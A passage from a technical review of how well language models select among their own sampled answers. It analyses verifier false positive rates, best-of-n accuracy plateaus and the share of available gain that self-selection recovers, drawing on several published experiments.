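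Gap@k is the share of submissions that the judge accepts minus the share that pass the hidden tests, when the system chooses among k programs. When the model was the judge, gap@k rose from 0.20 with one program to 0.588 with sixteen, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

The gap grows with the number of programs for any judge that accepts some wrong ones, because the judge is more likely to accept at least one program. A growing gap therefore doesn't mean that the judge became worse. The gap approaches the share of accepted programs that are wrong, averaged over problems. With sixteen programs, the judge accepted about 88% of the submissions, and roughly two thirds of those were wrong.

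The flat success rate is more informative. In Zhou's test with one program per problem, 30% of programs were correct, and the same judge accepted 88% of the correct programs and 44.5% of the wrong ones. Those figures give a verifier gain of 16 points, but selecting from sixteen programs raised the success rate by only two. A likely reason is that the judge is better at telling easy problems from hard ones than at telling correct programs from wrong ones for the same problem, and rates pooled across problems overstate how well such a judge can select.

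Zhou had other models judge the same candidates, some with both a strict and a lenient prompt. Zhou also had the Qwen3 models repeat the task after committing to their own solutions. The table gives gap@16 for each case. A negative value means the judge accepted a smaller share of submissions than were correct.

| Judge | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt | Own solution first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (wrote the programs) | 0.588 | – | 0.637 |
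| Qwen3-4B | – | – | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | – | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 0.225 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.522 | 0.637 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.106 | 0.722 | – |
| Ministral-3-8B | −0.094 | 0.155 | – |

The model that wrote the programs has the largest gap under the strict prompt, but it is also the smallest of the models used as judges. Gemma-3-12B, which is from another family, has a gap nearly as large, and in the test with one program per problem it accepted 60% of the wrong programs, more than the model that wrote them did. For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the wording of the prompt changed the gap by more than 0.8. The experiment therefore shows that a model accepted many of its own wrong programs, but it doesn't show that having written them was the reason.

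The pattern also appeared on the thirty 2024 AIME problems, where Ministral-3-8B judged its own solutions and had a gap@16 of 0.348. Nearly a third of those solutions had no readable final answer, so the figure is less reliable.

### Committing to an answer first

Making the judge solve the problem first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B but increased it for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Zhou concludes that the method helps only judges that can solve the task. The 8B model is the only larger judge in the table with figures for both conditions, so it is unclear how capable a judge must be for the method to help.

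If a question has a single final answer and a judge accepts only answers that match one it reached independently, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B accepted 72% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution, and 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first.

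The conditions were unusually favourable because the wrong answers came from a model that had to reply without extended reasoning and was right only 20 to 30% of the time, while the judge, reasoning at length, could solve about 93% of the same problems. In the medical image experiment, where a second attempt was right only 8% of the time, the same rule would have accepted most of the errors. Having the judge commit to its own answer first can remove the influence of the candidate answer, but it doesn't help when the judge lacks the knowledge to solve the problem. In ordinary best-of-n sampling, the model solves and checks with the same ability, so its own fresh answer is least reliable on the questions with many wrong candidates.

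### When a model rejects correct answers

Self-verification can also fail because the model is too strict. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on four tasks whose solutions a program can check. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it assigns colours so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacked blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised.

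Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 propose a solution and judge it. If GPT-4 rejected the solution, it tried again with its own criticism in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they sampled up to 15 solutions from the original prompt and checked them with a program that makes no errors.

| Task | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, GPT-4 checks | Accuracy, program checks |
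|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% | 5% | 3% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% | 16% | 2% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% | 40% | 55% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% | 4% | 0% | 9% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 often cited connections that did not exist. It rejected valid solutions, moved on to worse ones and ran out of rounds. The rejection rates cannot have been measured only on its own solutions, since 103 of the 500 plans in the Mystery Blocksworld test were valid and GPT-4 solved 4% of those problems. The fall in accuracy from 16% to 2% in graph colouring is more direct evidence that it discarded its own correct work. The results of Lu and colleagues and Zhou suggest that newer models more often err by accepting wrong answers, though Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B under the strict prompt are exceptions.

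The two failures affect a best-of-n curve differently. The table compares three verifiers under accept/reject selection, using independent samples from a generator that is right 20% of the time. If the verifier rejects every sample, the result counts as incorrect.

| Samples | Lenient (τ = 0.9, f = 0.3) | Strict (τ = 0.09, f = 0.03) | Strict, no false acceptances (τ = 0.09, f = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
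| 1 | 18.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| 16 | 42.9% | 21.3% | 25.2% |
| 64 | 42.9% | 40.1% | 68.7% |
| no limit | 42.9% | 42.9% | 100% |

The lenient verifier is the one from the earlier worked example, whose curve flattens early. The strict verifier in the middle column is one tenth as likely to accept either a correct or an incorrect answer, so it has the same ceiling but needs far more samples to approach it. Half the time, it still rejects all sixteen samples. If the system submits a rejected answer when this happens, the curve starts near 20% instead of near zero but climbs just as slowly.

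In graph colouring, GPT-4 rarely accepted any answer, and it accepted wrong colourings more often (6.5%) than correct ones (4.2%). A colouring it accepted was therefore less likely to be correct than an average one. If samples are independent and each has a 16% chance of being correct, these rates limit best-of-n accuracy to 11%, which is below the accuracy of a single answer. In Mystery Blocksworld, acceptance was so rare that 15 samples would usually include no accepted answer, so the ceiling would have little effect on accuracy.

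Under top-score selection, strictness alone leaves no mark, because only the ranking counts.

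## What a best-of-n curve reveals about the false positive rate

The lenient verifier in the last table accepts 30% of wrong answers and the first strict one accepts 3%, yet both curves approach 42.9%, so the plateau alone can't distinguish them. With accept/reject selection on a single question, the plateau gives the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate, but neither rate by itself.

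### Reading the plateau

The plateau S is the precision of the verifier's acceptances. Solving the ceiling formula for the error rates gives

f/τ = p(1 − S) / ((1 − p)S).

Suppose the model answers correctly 30% of the time and accuracy levels off at 60%. The ratio of the false positive rate f to the true positive rate τ is then 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers would accept 26% of wrong ones, and one that accepts half of the correct answers would accept 14%. Since τ cannot exceed 1, f is at most 29%.

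One more number separates the two rates: the share s of all answers that the verifier accepts. Anyone with the verifier's log can compute it without an answer key. Then

f = s(1 − S)/(1 − p) and τ = sS/p.

If the verifier in the example accepts 45% of all answers, f is 26% and τ is 90%. If it accepts 4.5%, f is 2.6% and τ is 9%. If the system abstains whenever the verifier rejects every sample, accuracy with one sample is τp, so the start of the curve can replace the log.

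The estimate is only as accurate as the reading of the plateau. In the example, an error of three percentage points in either direction would put f/τ at 0.25 or 0.32, which is tolerable. When the plateau is near 100%, small errors change the ratio by a much larger factor. With p at 0.3, a plateau of 97% implies a ratio of 0.013, and a plateau of 99% implies 0.004.

For top-score selection, the same plateau instead measures the slope of the ROC curve at its origin. With p = 0.3 and S = 60%, the slope is 3.5, meaning that the very highest scores multiply the odds of correctness by 3.5. The slope does not give the false positive rate at any threshold one would ordinarily use. Applying the accept/reject formula here can therefore be misleading, as the three-level verifier described earlier shows. Its accuracy tends to 7.9%, which under that formula would mean that it accepts wrong answers five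 times as readily as correct ones. But at the threshold that admits medium scores, it accepts correct answers four times as readily as wrong ones.

### Reading the first step

With two samples, top-score selection can help only if one answer is correct and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). A random choice would then be right half the time, and the verifier's choice is right with probability equal to the AUROC. This explains the formula given earlier for the gain from one sample to two:

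p(1 − p)(2·AUROC − 1).

If p is 0.3 and best-of-2 accuracy is 40%, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 21, and the AUROC is about 0.74. These values don't determine the limit of best-of-n accuracy as n grows. The table shows this with three verifiers that all have p = 0.3 and the same AUROC. Each verifier answers only yes or no, and ties are broken at random.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | No limit |
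|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47.6% | 0% | 30% | 40% | 55.9% | 93.1% | 100% |
| 66.7% | 19.0% | 30% | 40% | 51.1% | 59.9% | 60% |
| 100% | 52.4% | 30% | 40% | 44.4% | 45.0% | 45% |

For such a verifier, the two ends of the curve determine both rates, because the first step gives τ − f and the plateau gives f/τ. This does not work with graded scores, because the first step then gives the AUROC and the plateau gives the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, which describe different parts of that curve.

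Adam Scherlis's post *a generalization of roc auc for binary classifiers*, which inspired the integral formula of Dorner and colleagues, describes measures for the parts in between. One such measure is how often a correct answer outscores all of M wrong answers. As M grows, this measure depends more on the strictest thresholds, so it suits a problem like the AIME one, with a single correct solution among 200.

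### Extrapolating from small n

Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy at small n cannot determine the limit that accuracy approaches under top-score selection as n grows. For any verifier whose limit is below 100%, any n and any tolerance, there are two other verifiers whose accuracy matches the given one within that tolerance up to n samples, but one has a limit of zero and the other 100%.

A small change to the scores is enough to produce such a pair. Suppose one in 10,000 of the model's answers, all of them wrong, are moved above all the others. A batch of 16 samples contains one of these answers only 0.16% of the time, so accuracy up to n = 16 changes by at most 0.16 points. But as n grows, the chance of selecting one of them approaches 100%, so accuracy falls to zero. If the promoted answers are correct instead, accuracy rises to 100%. A concave ROC curve rules out the first case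 but not the second, so concavity gives no useful upper bound on the limit.

In a less extreme example from their experiments, Qwen3-1.7B answered one GSM8K question 1,000 times, and several other models scored the answers. Best-of-n accuracy was almost identical for these verifiers up to n = 3 and then diverged, because their ROC curves were similar at lenient thresholds and different at strict ones. On the full GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers at small n but noticeably different at larger n. The curves in the single-question experiment nearly matched for only three samples, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how long a curve one would need in practice.

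Accept/reject selection at a fixed threshold is easier to extrapolate. For a single question, the curve depends on only two numbers, so two exact points on it determine the rest. If the system abstains when nothing passes, the accuracy plateaus at S₁²/(2S₁ − S₂), where S₁ and S₂ are the accuracies with one and two samples. Accuracies of 27% and 41.85% imply a plateau of 60%. But an error of one percentage point in the second figure changes the predicted plateau to about 55% or 65%, and the formula does not hold for an average over questions. Dorner and colleagues' impossibility result for rejection sampling concerns a different case, in which the system uses more samples to apply a stricter threshold.

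### Forecasts from labelled pilots

Iyengar forecasts accuracy at large n from a pilot, usually of 8 to 64 answers per question, with the verifier's verdict and a correctness label for every answer. The method uses these data to estimate how difficulty varies between questions, how often the verifier accepts correct answers, and how its false positive rate varies. It then averages the single-question formula over the fitted population. The table compares the method's average errors, in percentage points, with those of a power law fitted only to the pilot's accuracy curve, or to its coverage curve when coverage is the target. It includes the few errors already mentioned.

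| Target of the forecast | Iyengar's method | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Accept/reject, simulated verifier, MATH and CodeContests | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Accept/reject, language model judging bug fixes, SWE-bench Verified | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Accept/reject, public tests, CodeContests | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Accept/reject, original tests, HumanEval | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Coverage, MATH and CodeContests | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Coverage, pool of 175 bug-fixing systems | 2.2 | 1.9 |
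| Top-score, SWE-bench Verified | 3.3 | 1.6 |

A power law fitted to the early part of the curve keeps predicting growth after the verifier's false acceptances have stopped accuracy from rising. That explains the large gap in the first row, but the test also favoured the method, because the false positive rates of Iyengar's simulated verifier were drawn from a beta distribution, the family that the method fits. For coverage, which doesn't depend on the verifier, the power law does as well as the method or slightly better.

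The last row agrees with the theorem, because a forecast of top-score selection depends on assumptions about the extreme scores. At 16 attempts, Iyengar's forecast from the same data was 2.4 points too high with the measured tails of the score distribution and 7.4 points too low with the tails of a normal distribution.

For accept/reject selection, labeling the pilot answers makes it possible to estimate f from the verdicts on the wrong ones, even when n is too small for false acceptances to affect the accuracy curve much. The remaining assumptions are that verdicts are independent within a question and that the pilot resembles later use. When Iyengar built a small pilot from the oldest of the 175 systems, every forecasting method badly underestimated how well the newer ones would perform.

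### Averages over many questions

Applying the single-question formula to a benchmark average can give the wrong result even for a simple verifier. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) provides a test of this, because it reports results for verifiers with known error rates. A small model with a single-sample accuracy of 20.9% generated 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. The experiment started from a perfect verifier and reversed a chosen share of its verdicts, so reversing 10% gives τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The last column shows the result of applying the inverse formula to the averages, assuming that the system submits a random accepted answer.

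| Verdicts reversed | Best-of-32 accuracy | True f/τ | Inferred f/τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 0 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 53.1% | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 30% | 28.7% | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 21.1% | 1 | 0.99 |

With 10% of verdicts reversed, the inferred ratio is twice the true one. The error comes from the spread in difficulty, which lowers the average ceiling, as in the model of easy and hard tasks, and the formula counts this shortfall as verifier error. Too few samples cannot explain the error, because this verifier accepts at least a tenth of the answers to every question, so 32 samples bring accuracy close to its plateau.

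In the first row, the verifier makes no errors. Accuracy stops at 77.2% because none of the 32 samples is correct for the remaining questions, yet the formula gives a false positive rate of 8%. This case is recognizable because the accuracy curve matches the coverage curve. When the verifier also makes mistakes, both its errors and the lack of correct samples lower the plateau. Removing the questions without a correct sample reduces the inferred ratio in the second row from 0.23 to 0.17, which is still well above 0.11.

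A verifier that looked only at the answer's format reached 21.3%, about the same as one with half its verdicts reversed. A plateau near single-sample accuracy therefore shows that the verdicts carry little information about correctness, but it doesn't show whether they are random or follow a consistent rule unrelated to correctness.

If f/τ is the same on every question, one can repair the inference by using the whole distribution of success rates instead of its average. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes this distribution with Cover@t, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least a fraction t of its attempts. The paper proves that pass@k is an average of Cover@t over all t, with weights k(1 − t)^(k−1). At k = 100, half of the weight lies below t = 0.7%, so pass@100 depends mainly on whether the model has any chance of solving a question,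 whereas the ceiling depends on how good that chance is. For a question that the model solves in 1% of its attempts, pass@100 is 63%, but at f/τ = 0.11 the ceiling is only 8%.

### Guesses and flawed reasoning in pass@k

Comparing accuracy with coverage assumes that coverage mostly counts correct answers the model didn't reach by luck. When few answers are possible, lucky guesses can account for most of the coverage. Dragoi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 tries on a set of probability problems from OMEGA, a collection of generated mathematics tasks. The correct answers in that test set take only 30 different values. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, leaves purely multiple-choice benchmarks out of its pass@k comparison for the same reason.

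With four options, uniform guessing gives a pass@8 of 90%. Real models guess less evenly. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), Qwen3-4B answered 42.2% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a four-option subset of GPQA, correctly with one sample. If it knew some answers and guessed uniformly at the rest, its pass@8 would be 92%. The measured pass@8 was 69.2%, so the model often repeats the same wrong option. Doubling the samples to 16 raised coverage to 74.7%, but the accuracy of the paper's own selection method rose only from 44.9% to 45.5%. An unknown part of the 29-point gap between coverage and selection accuracy at 16 samples consists of correct guesses that no judge with the model's own knowledge could recognise.

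Guessing also lowers the AUROC inferred from the first step of a curve. Under the same know-or-guess assumption, 46% of Qwen3-4B's correct answers would be lucky guesses. A verifier that recognised everything the model knows but could not tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones would have an AUROC of 0.77 over the whole benchmark. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) derives an upper bound of this kind for scores based on how often a model's samples agree. All sixteen pairs of model and multiple-choice benchmark it tested stayed below that bound.

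Open-ended mathematics has a similar problem when flawed reasoning ends in the right number. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happened with Minerva, an early mathematical model from Google. They read one answer from the 62-billion-parameter version to each of 100 MATH questions, and estimated that 8% of the solutions with a correct final answer had incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The share was 30% at the hardest level.

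False positives were a bigger problem with large numbers of samples. Minerva's pass@256 was 84.5%, against 43.4% for majority voting. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected questions on which the vote failed and a single sample had the right answer, and estimated that 30% of those samples used flawed reasoning. After correcting for this, they put pass@256 above 68%, so its lead over majority voting could shrink from 41 points to as few as 25.

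*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with newer models. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct wrote solutions to 90 AIME problems, a reward model of the same size selected among them, and people checked the reasoning step by step. Flawed solutions accounted for a much larger share of pass@N than of best-of-N, so the gap between the two curves was smaller by human judgment than by automatic scoring. One flawed solution simply assumed three values of an unknown function. The paper did not test models that reason at length, so the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain.

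Both papers use "false positive rate" to mean the share of solutions with correct final answers that have bad reasoning, a third meaning of the term after the two discussed earlier. Solutions of this kind also affect the usual rates. When a verifier correctly rejects one for its reasoning, scoring by final answer counts this as rejecting a correct answer. If 30% of the solutions with correct final answers are flawed and the verifier rejects every one of them, its measured true positive rate cannot exceed 70%.

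### Labelling a sample of verdicts

Plotting a best-of-n curve requires an answer key to measure accuracy. Anyone with that key and a record of the verifier's verdicts can calculate the false positive rate f directly, by dividing the number of wrong answers the verifier accepted by the total number of wrong answers. Inferring f from the curve is useful mainly to readers who have only the curve.

In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), people judged 200 cases, about half of them valid, without seeing the verifier's decisions. The verifier had accepted two invalid cases and rejected two valid ones, so both error rates were 2.0%. With only two false positives among about 100 invalid cases, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.2% to 7%. For a model that is right 20% of the time, the ceiling on best-of-n accuracy could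 therefore be anywhere from 78% to 99%. Predicting a good verifier's plateau takes many more wrong answers than this, and an accurate model produces them slowly. At 95% accuracy, 1,000 labelled answers include only about 50 wrong ones.

The labelled answers must also come from the model that generates the best-of-n samples. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) computes both rates separately for each pair of model and verifier, using 413,562 judgments on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. It also warns that small labelled sets make corrected estimates unstable.

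Once τ and f are available, the acceptance rate on new, unlabelled questions gives an estimate of the model's accuracy there. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the standard correction, which in the notation here is

p = (s − f)/(τ − f).

With an acceptance rate of s = 0.42, a true positive rate of τ = 0.9 and a false positive rate of f = 0.3, the estimated accuracy is (s − f)/(τ − f) = 20%, which matches the first worked example. If the true f were 0.35, the same acceptance rate would mean an accuracy of 13%, so an error in the rates measured on labelled samples leads to an error in the estimated accuracy.

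Estimating the false positive rate without any labels requires strong assumptions. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), the paper on Weaver, estimates the error rates of several verifiers from how often their verdicts agree, using a few labels to fix the overall share of correct answers. The method assumes that the verifiers err independently, given whether an answer is correct. Repeated verdicts from one model are unlikely to satisfy this assumption, and even different judges may not. In the Weaver data, Iyengar found that at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that without true labels, no amount of self-evaluation can guarantee a good estimate of calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The theorem does not cover false positive rates,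 but an acceptance rate alone does not determine them either, since many combinations of p, τ and f produce the same s.

A curve is still useful alongside the labels because it tests the assumptions that connect error rates to accuracy. In the GSM8K experiment with 10% of verdicts reversed, the known error rates and the average success rate predict a plateau of 70%, but the measured accuracy was 53%. Since the error rates were correct, the gap suggests that variation between questions is responsible. If the prediction still failed after accounting for that variation, the next explanation to check would be that the verdicts depend on one another.

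The curve also measures how often the highest-scoring answers are correct. These are the answers that top-score selection picks at large n, but a random sample of verdicts includes few of them. Best-of-n accuracy at a large n is estimated by labelling the winners of many batches of that size and taking the share that are correct.

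## How much of the available gain self-selection recovers

The true and false positive rates describe a verifier's separate judgments. They do not show directly how close selection comes to a perfect selector. That is what the recovered share, introduced earlier, measures:

recovered share = (best-of-n accuracy − single-sample accuracy) / (pass@n − single-sample accuracy).

The share recovered is the selector's accuracy gain over a random choice among the samples, divided by the headroom, which is the gain a perfect selector would achieve. A random choice therefore recovers 0% on average, and a perfect selector recovers 100%. The share is negative if the selector does worse than a random choice. For a benchmark, one averages each accuracy over all questions before dividing.

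### Telling answers apart and choosing between them

A verifier can separate correct answers from wrong ones very well across a benchmark and still recover none of the available gain. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on half of the benchmark and a 10% chance on the other half. The verifier detects only whether a question is easy or hard, so it scores every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.1. These scores are perfectly calibrated, and their AUROC over the whole benchmark is 0.90. But all answers to the same question tie, so the selector chooses at random and the recovered share is 0%.

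If the verifier ranks answers to the same question better than chance, selection raises accuracy with two samples, and the recovered share is exactly 2 · AUROC − 1, where the AUROC covers only answers to that question. With more samples, better-than-chance ranking doesn't guarantee a gain. The earlier verifier with three score levels, whose AUROC is 0.79, is an example. The table gives its recovered share under top-score selection, and under accept/reject selection when medium and high scores both count as acceptance.

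| Samples | Headroom | Top-score selection | Accept/reject selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 points | 57% | 44% |
| 4 | 46 points | 48% | 53% |
| 8 | 64 points | 34% | 50% |
| 16 | 70 points | 16% | 48% |
| 32 | 70 points | −6% | 48% |

The recovered share therefore depends on the verifier, the selection rule and the number of samples. It can also fall while accuracy improves. When Brown and colleagues tested the smaller Llama model on MATH, the selector that improved most gained about one point of accuracy between 100 and 10,000 samples, but its recovered share fell from about 24% to 20% because coverage rose much more.

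Good ranking also has no effect on a question where the samples are all correct or all wrong, so even an excellent verifier improves accuracy only a little on a benchmark that is much too easy or much too hard for the generator.

### Two models on 86 AIME problems

The figures of 54.7% and 41.9% that Jain reported for GPT-5.4-mini mean that it had a correct answer among its eight samples on 47 of the 86 AIME problems and selected one on 36. Jain puts the recovered share at 36%, which implies a single-sample accuracy b of about 35%:

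(41.9 − b) / (54.7 − b) = 0.36, so b = (41.9 − 0.36 · 54.7) / 0.64 = 34.7.

If Jain measures the headroom from average single-sample accuracy, a random choice would be right on about 30 problems, compared with 36 for the model's own choice and 47 for a perfect selector.

The same result looks better when measured only on the 47 problems with at least one correct sample. The model chose correctly on 36 of them, or 77%. However, a random choice would have been right on about 63%, because many of these problems had several correct samples.

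The other generator, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered 43%, compared with 36% for GPT-5.4-mini. This difference is small because GPT-5.4-mini's headroom is about 17 problems, so one more correct selection would have raised its share to 42%.

Jain also had other models select the answers. A stronger verifier from another family raised accuracy by 3.5 points over self-selection, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. Jain concludes that an outside verifier helps only if it is at least as capable as the generator. But with 86 problems, these changes are a net gain of three problems and a net loss of two. Even if the stronger verifier changed only three outcomes, chance alone would make all three improvements one time in eight. Majority voting did not close the gap either, which Jain attributes to the diversity of the answers.

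Jain calls the shortfall "a structural ceiling on same-model self-improvement". But figures for eight samples give only one point on each curve, so they do not show whether selected accuracy was still rising by then, had levelled off or had begun to fall.

### High overall agreement, poor selection

Real judges can come close to the extreme case of a verifier that scores only the difficulty of a question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, each with four responses from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. It had written none of them, so this was not self-verification. The recovered share here is a share of the possible gain in quality, as measured by reference scores for the responses.

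Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest recovered only 21% of the possible gain (confidence interval 19% to 23%), even though its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. Most of this agreement came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average score, the correlation fell to 0.27.

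Ties also made selection harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and all receive the same score. The selector picks one at random, so the expected quality is 0.74 and none of the available gain is recovered.

Better calibration does not help with this problem. Landesberg rescaled five judges' scores to match the reference scores more closely, without reversing the order of any two scores. The overall correlation improved by about 23% on average, but the share of the available gain that was recovered hardly changed.

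The recovered share depends on the candidates as well as the judge. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt's candidates, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovered share from 21% to 67%, because the same judge now had an easy mistake to avoid. Recovered shares from different sets of candidates are therefore hard to compare.

Two further tests more closely resemble best-of-n sampling in which a model chooses among its own answers. On 512 mathematics problems with right or wrong answers, a judge recovered 30% of the headroom, so subjective quality scores are not the only reason for low recovery. In a pilot with four responses from a single generator, GPT-4.1-mini reached an overall correlation of 0.70 with a stronger judge but recovered only 2.2% of the headroom. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so this figure is very uncertain.

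### Whether recovery improves with capability

Published results seem to disagree about whether stronger models are better at selecting among their own answers. The most optimistic results are in *Mind the Gap* (2025), by Song, Zhang and colleagues. They tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once.

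Song and colleagues' generation-verification gap is verifier gain with every question weighted equally. In their illustration, three of five answers to a word problem are correct. The verifier accepts two of the correct answers and one wrong one, so accuracy rises from 60% across all five answers to 66.7% among those accepted, a gap of 6.7 percentage points.

The relative gap is each question's gap divided by the difference between 100% and its single-sample accuracy, averaged over questions. In the illustration, it is 6.7/40, or 17%. With unlimited samples, pass@n reaches 100% on any question the model can solve at all, so the relative gap on such a question is the share of the available gain that accept/reject selection recovers in that limit.

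The preprint *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports both measures for each model. The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K. The models reasoned about each answer, rated it from 1 to 10, and accepted it if the rating was at least 8.

| Parameters | Single-sample accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 points | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 points | 3.1% |
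| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 points | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 points | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 points | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 points | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 points | 15.0% |

The relative gap, which is the fraction of a model's remaining errors that self-selection removes, grows with pre-training compute, except for a dip at 7 billion parameters. The absolute gap stays near two percentage points from 4 billion parameters up.

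Song and colleagues ran a second experiment that may explain why, varying the generator and the verifier separately. The gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator. Filtering by Qwen-2-72B raised the accuracy of Qwen-2-0.5B's answers by 21.6 points but raised the accuracy of its own answers by only 2.3. Filtering by the 0.5B model lowered the accuracy of the 72B model's answers by 3.1 points, in line with Jain's result for a weaker outside verifier. In self-verification, the generator and verifier improve together, so the two effects largely cancel.

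The less optimistic results use other measures. Lu and colleagues found almost no verifier gain when recent reasoning models judged their own answers. Jain found that the stronger generator had a larger shortfall (pass@8 minus the accuracy of the selected answers). The table uses two invented models to show that all of these trends can hold at once. For simplicity, it calculates the relative gap from benchmark averages and treats accuracy after selection as the verifier's precision.

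| Measure | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 20% | 60% |
| Accuracy after selection | 23% | 62% |
| pass@8 | 30% | 75% |
| Verifier gain | 3 points | 2 points |
| Relative gap | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Shortfall from pass@8 | 7 points | 13 points |
| Recovered share | 30% | 13% |

The stronger model looks better by the relative gap and worse by every other measure of selection. A shortfall can grow just because a model produces correct answers to more questions, which leaves more correct answers to miss. If Gemini-3.5-flash is the stronger of Jain's two generators, it has both the larger shortfall and the larger recovered share. This is possible if its headroom exceeds about 22 points.

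The shortfall also depends heavily on the number of samples. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, made 256 attempts at each MATH-500 problem. Coverage reached 88%, while majority voting levelled off at 45%, a shortfall of 43 points. GPT-5.4-mini's shortfall was only 13 points, but that doesn't show it selects better, because it drew only eight samples.

The studies used different models as well as different measures. Song and colleagues studied base models to avoid the effects of later training. When they repeated the analysis with instruction-tuned versions, the upward trend disappeared for Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5 but remained for Llama-2, though with only three models. They also trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models themselves had accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models. A model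 that has already learned from its own judgments thus gains little from applying them again. Something similar may have happened to the reasoning models that Lu and colleagues tested, although those models also had other kinds of training.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when training improved generation on a task, self-verification on the same task did not improve to match. Larger models don't necessarily benefit from checking their own answers either. In *SIEVE*, Kim asked six Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models with 2 to 31 billion parameters to check their own GSM8K answers, and the simple check did not raise accuracy for any of them. That experiment did not measure selection among several samples, so it provides little evidence about how much of the available gain self-selection recovers.

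The results of Song, Lu and Jain therefore do not contradict one another, but they do not show whether the recovered share rises or falls with model capability. A direct test would compare models of different strength on the same questions, with the same selection rule and several values of n. Jain's comparison is the closest to this, but a difference of about one problem between two models cannot establish a trend.

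### Looking for hidden knowledge

A model's internal activations may contain information about which answer is correct even when its verdicts fail to select a correct one. Researchers can look for this hidden knowledge with a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe on about 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. Qwen3-14B reasoned about each question and answered it, and a larger model marked the answer against the reference. The probe, a logistic regression, learned to predict these marks from Qwen3-14B's activations just before it wrote its answer. Xi and colleagues used separate validation questions to choose the layer, which was about 60% of the way through the network. The probe's training therefore relied on reference answers, which ordinary self-verification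 lacks.

On new TriviaQA questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.948 over all answers, and its confidence was off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 18 for the confidence the model stated in words. But when used to choose among samples, the probe was barely better than a majority vote. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-14B with 32 samples on TriviaQA and three other sets of factual questions. The single-sample figures come from a separate batch of answers, so the shares of the gain recovered are approximate.

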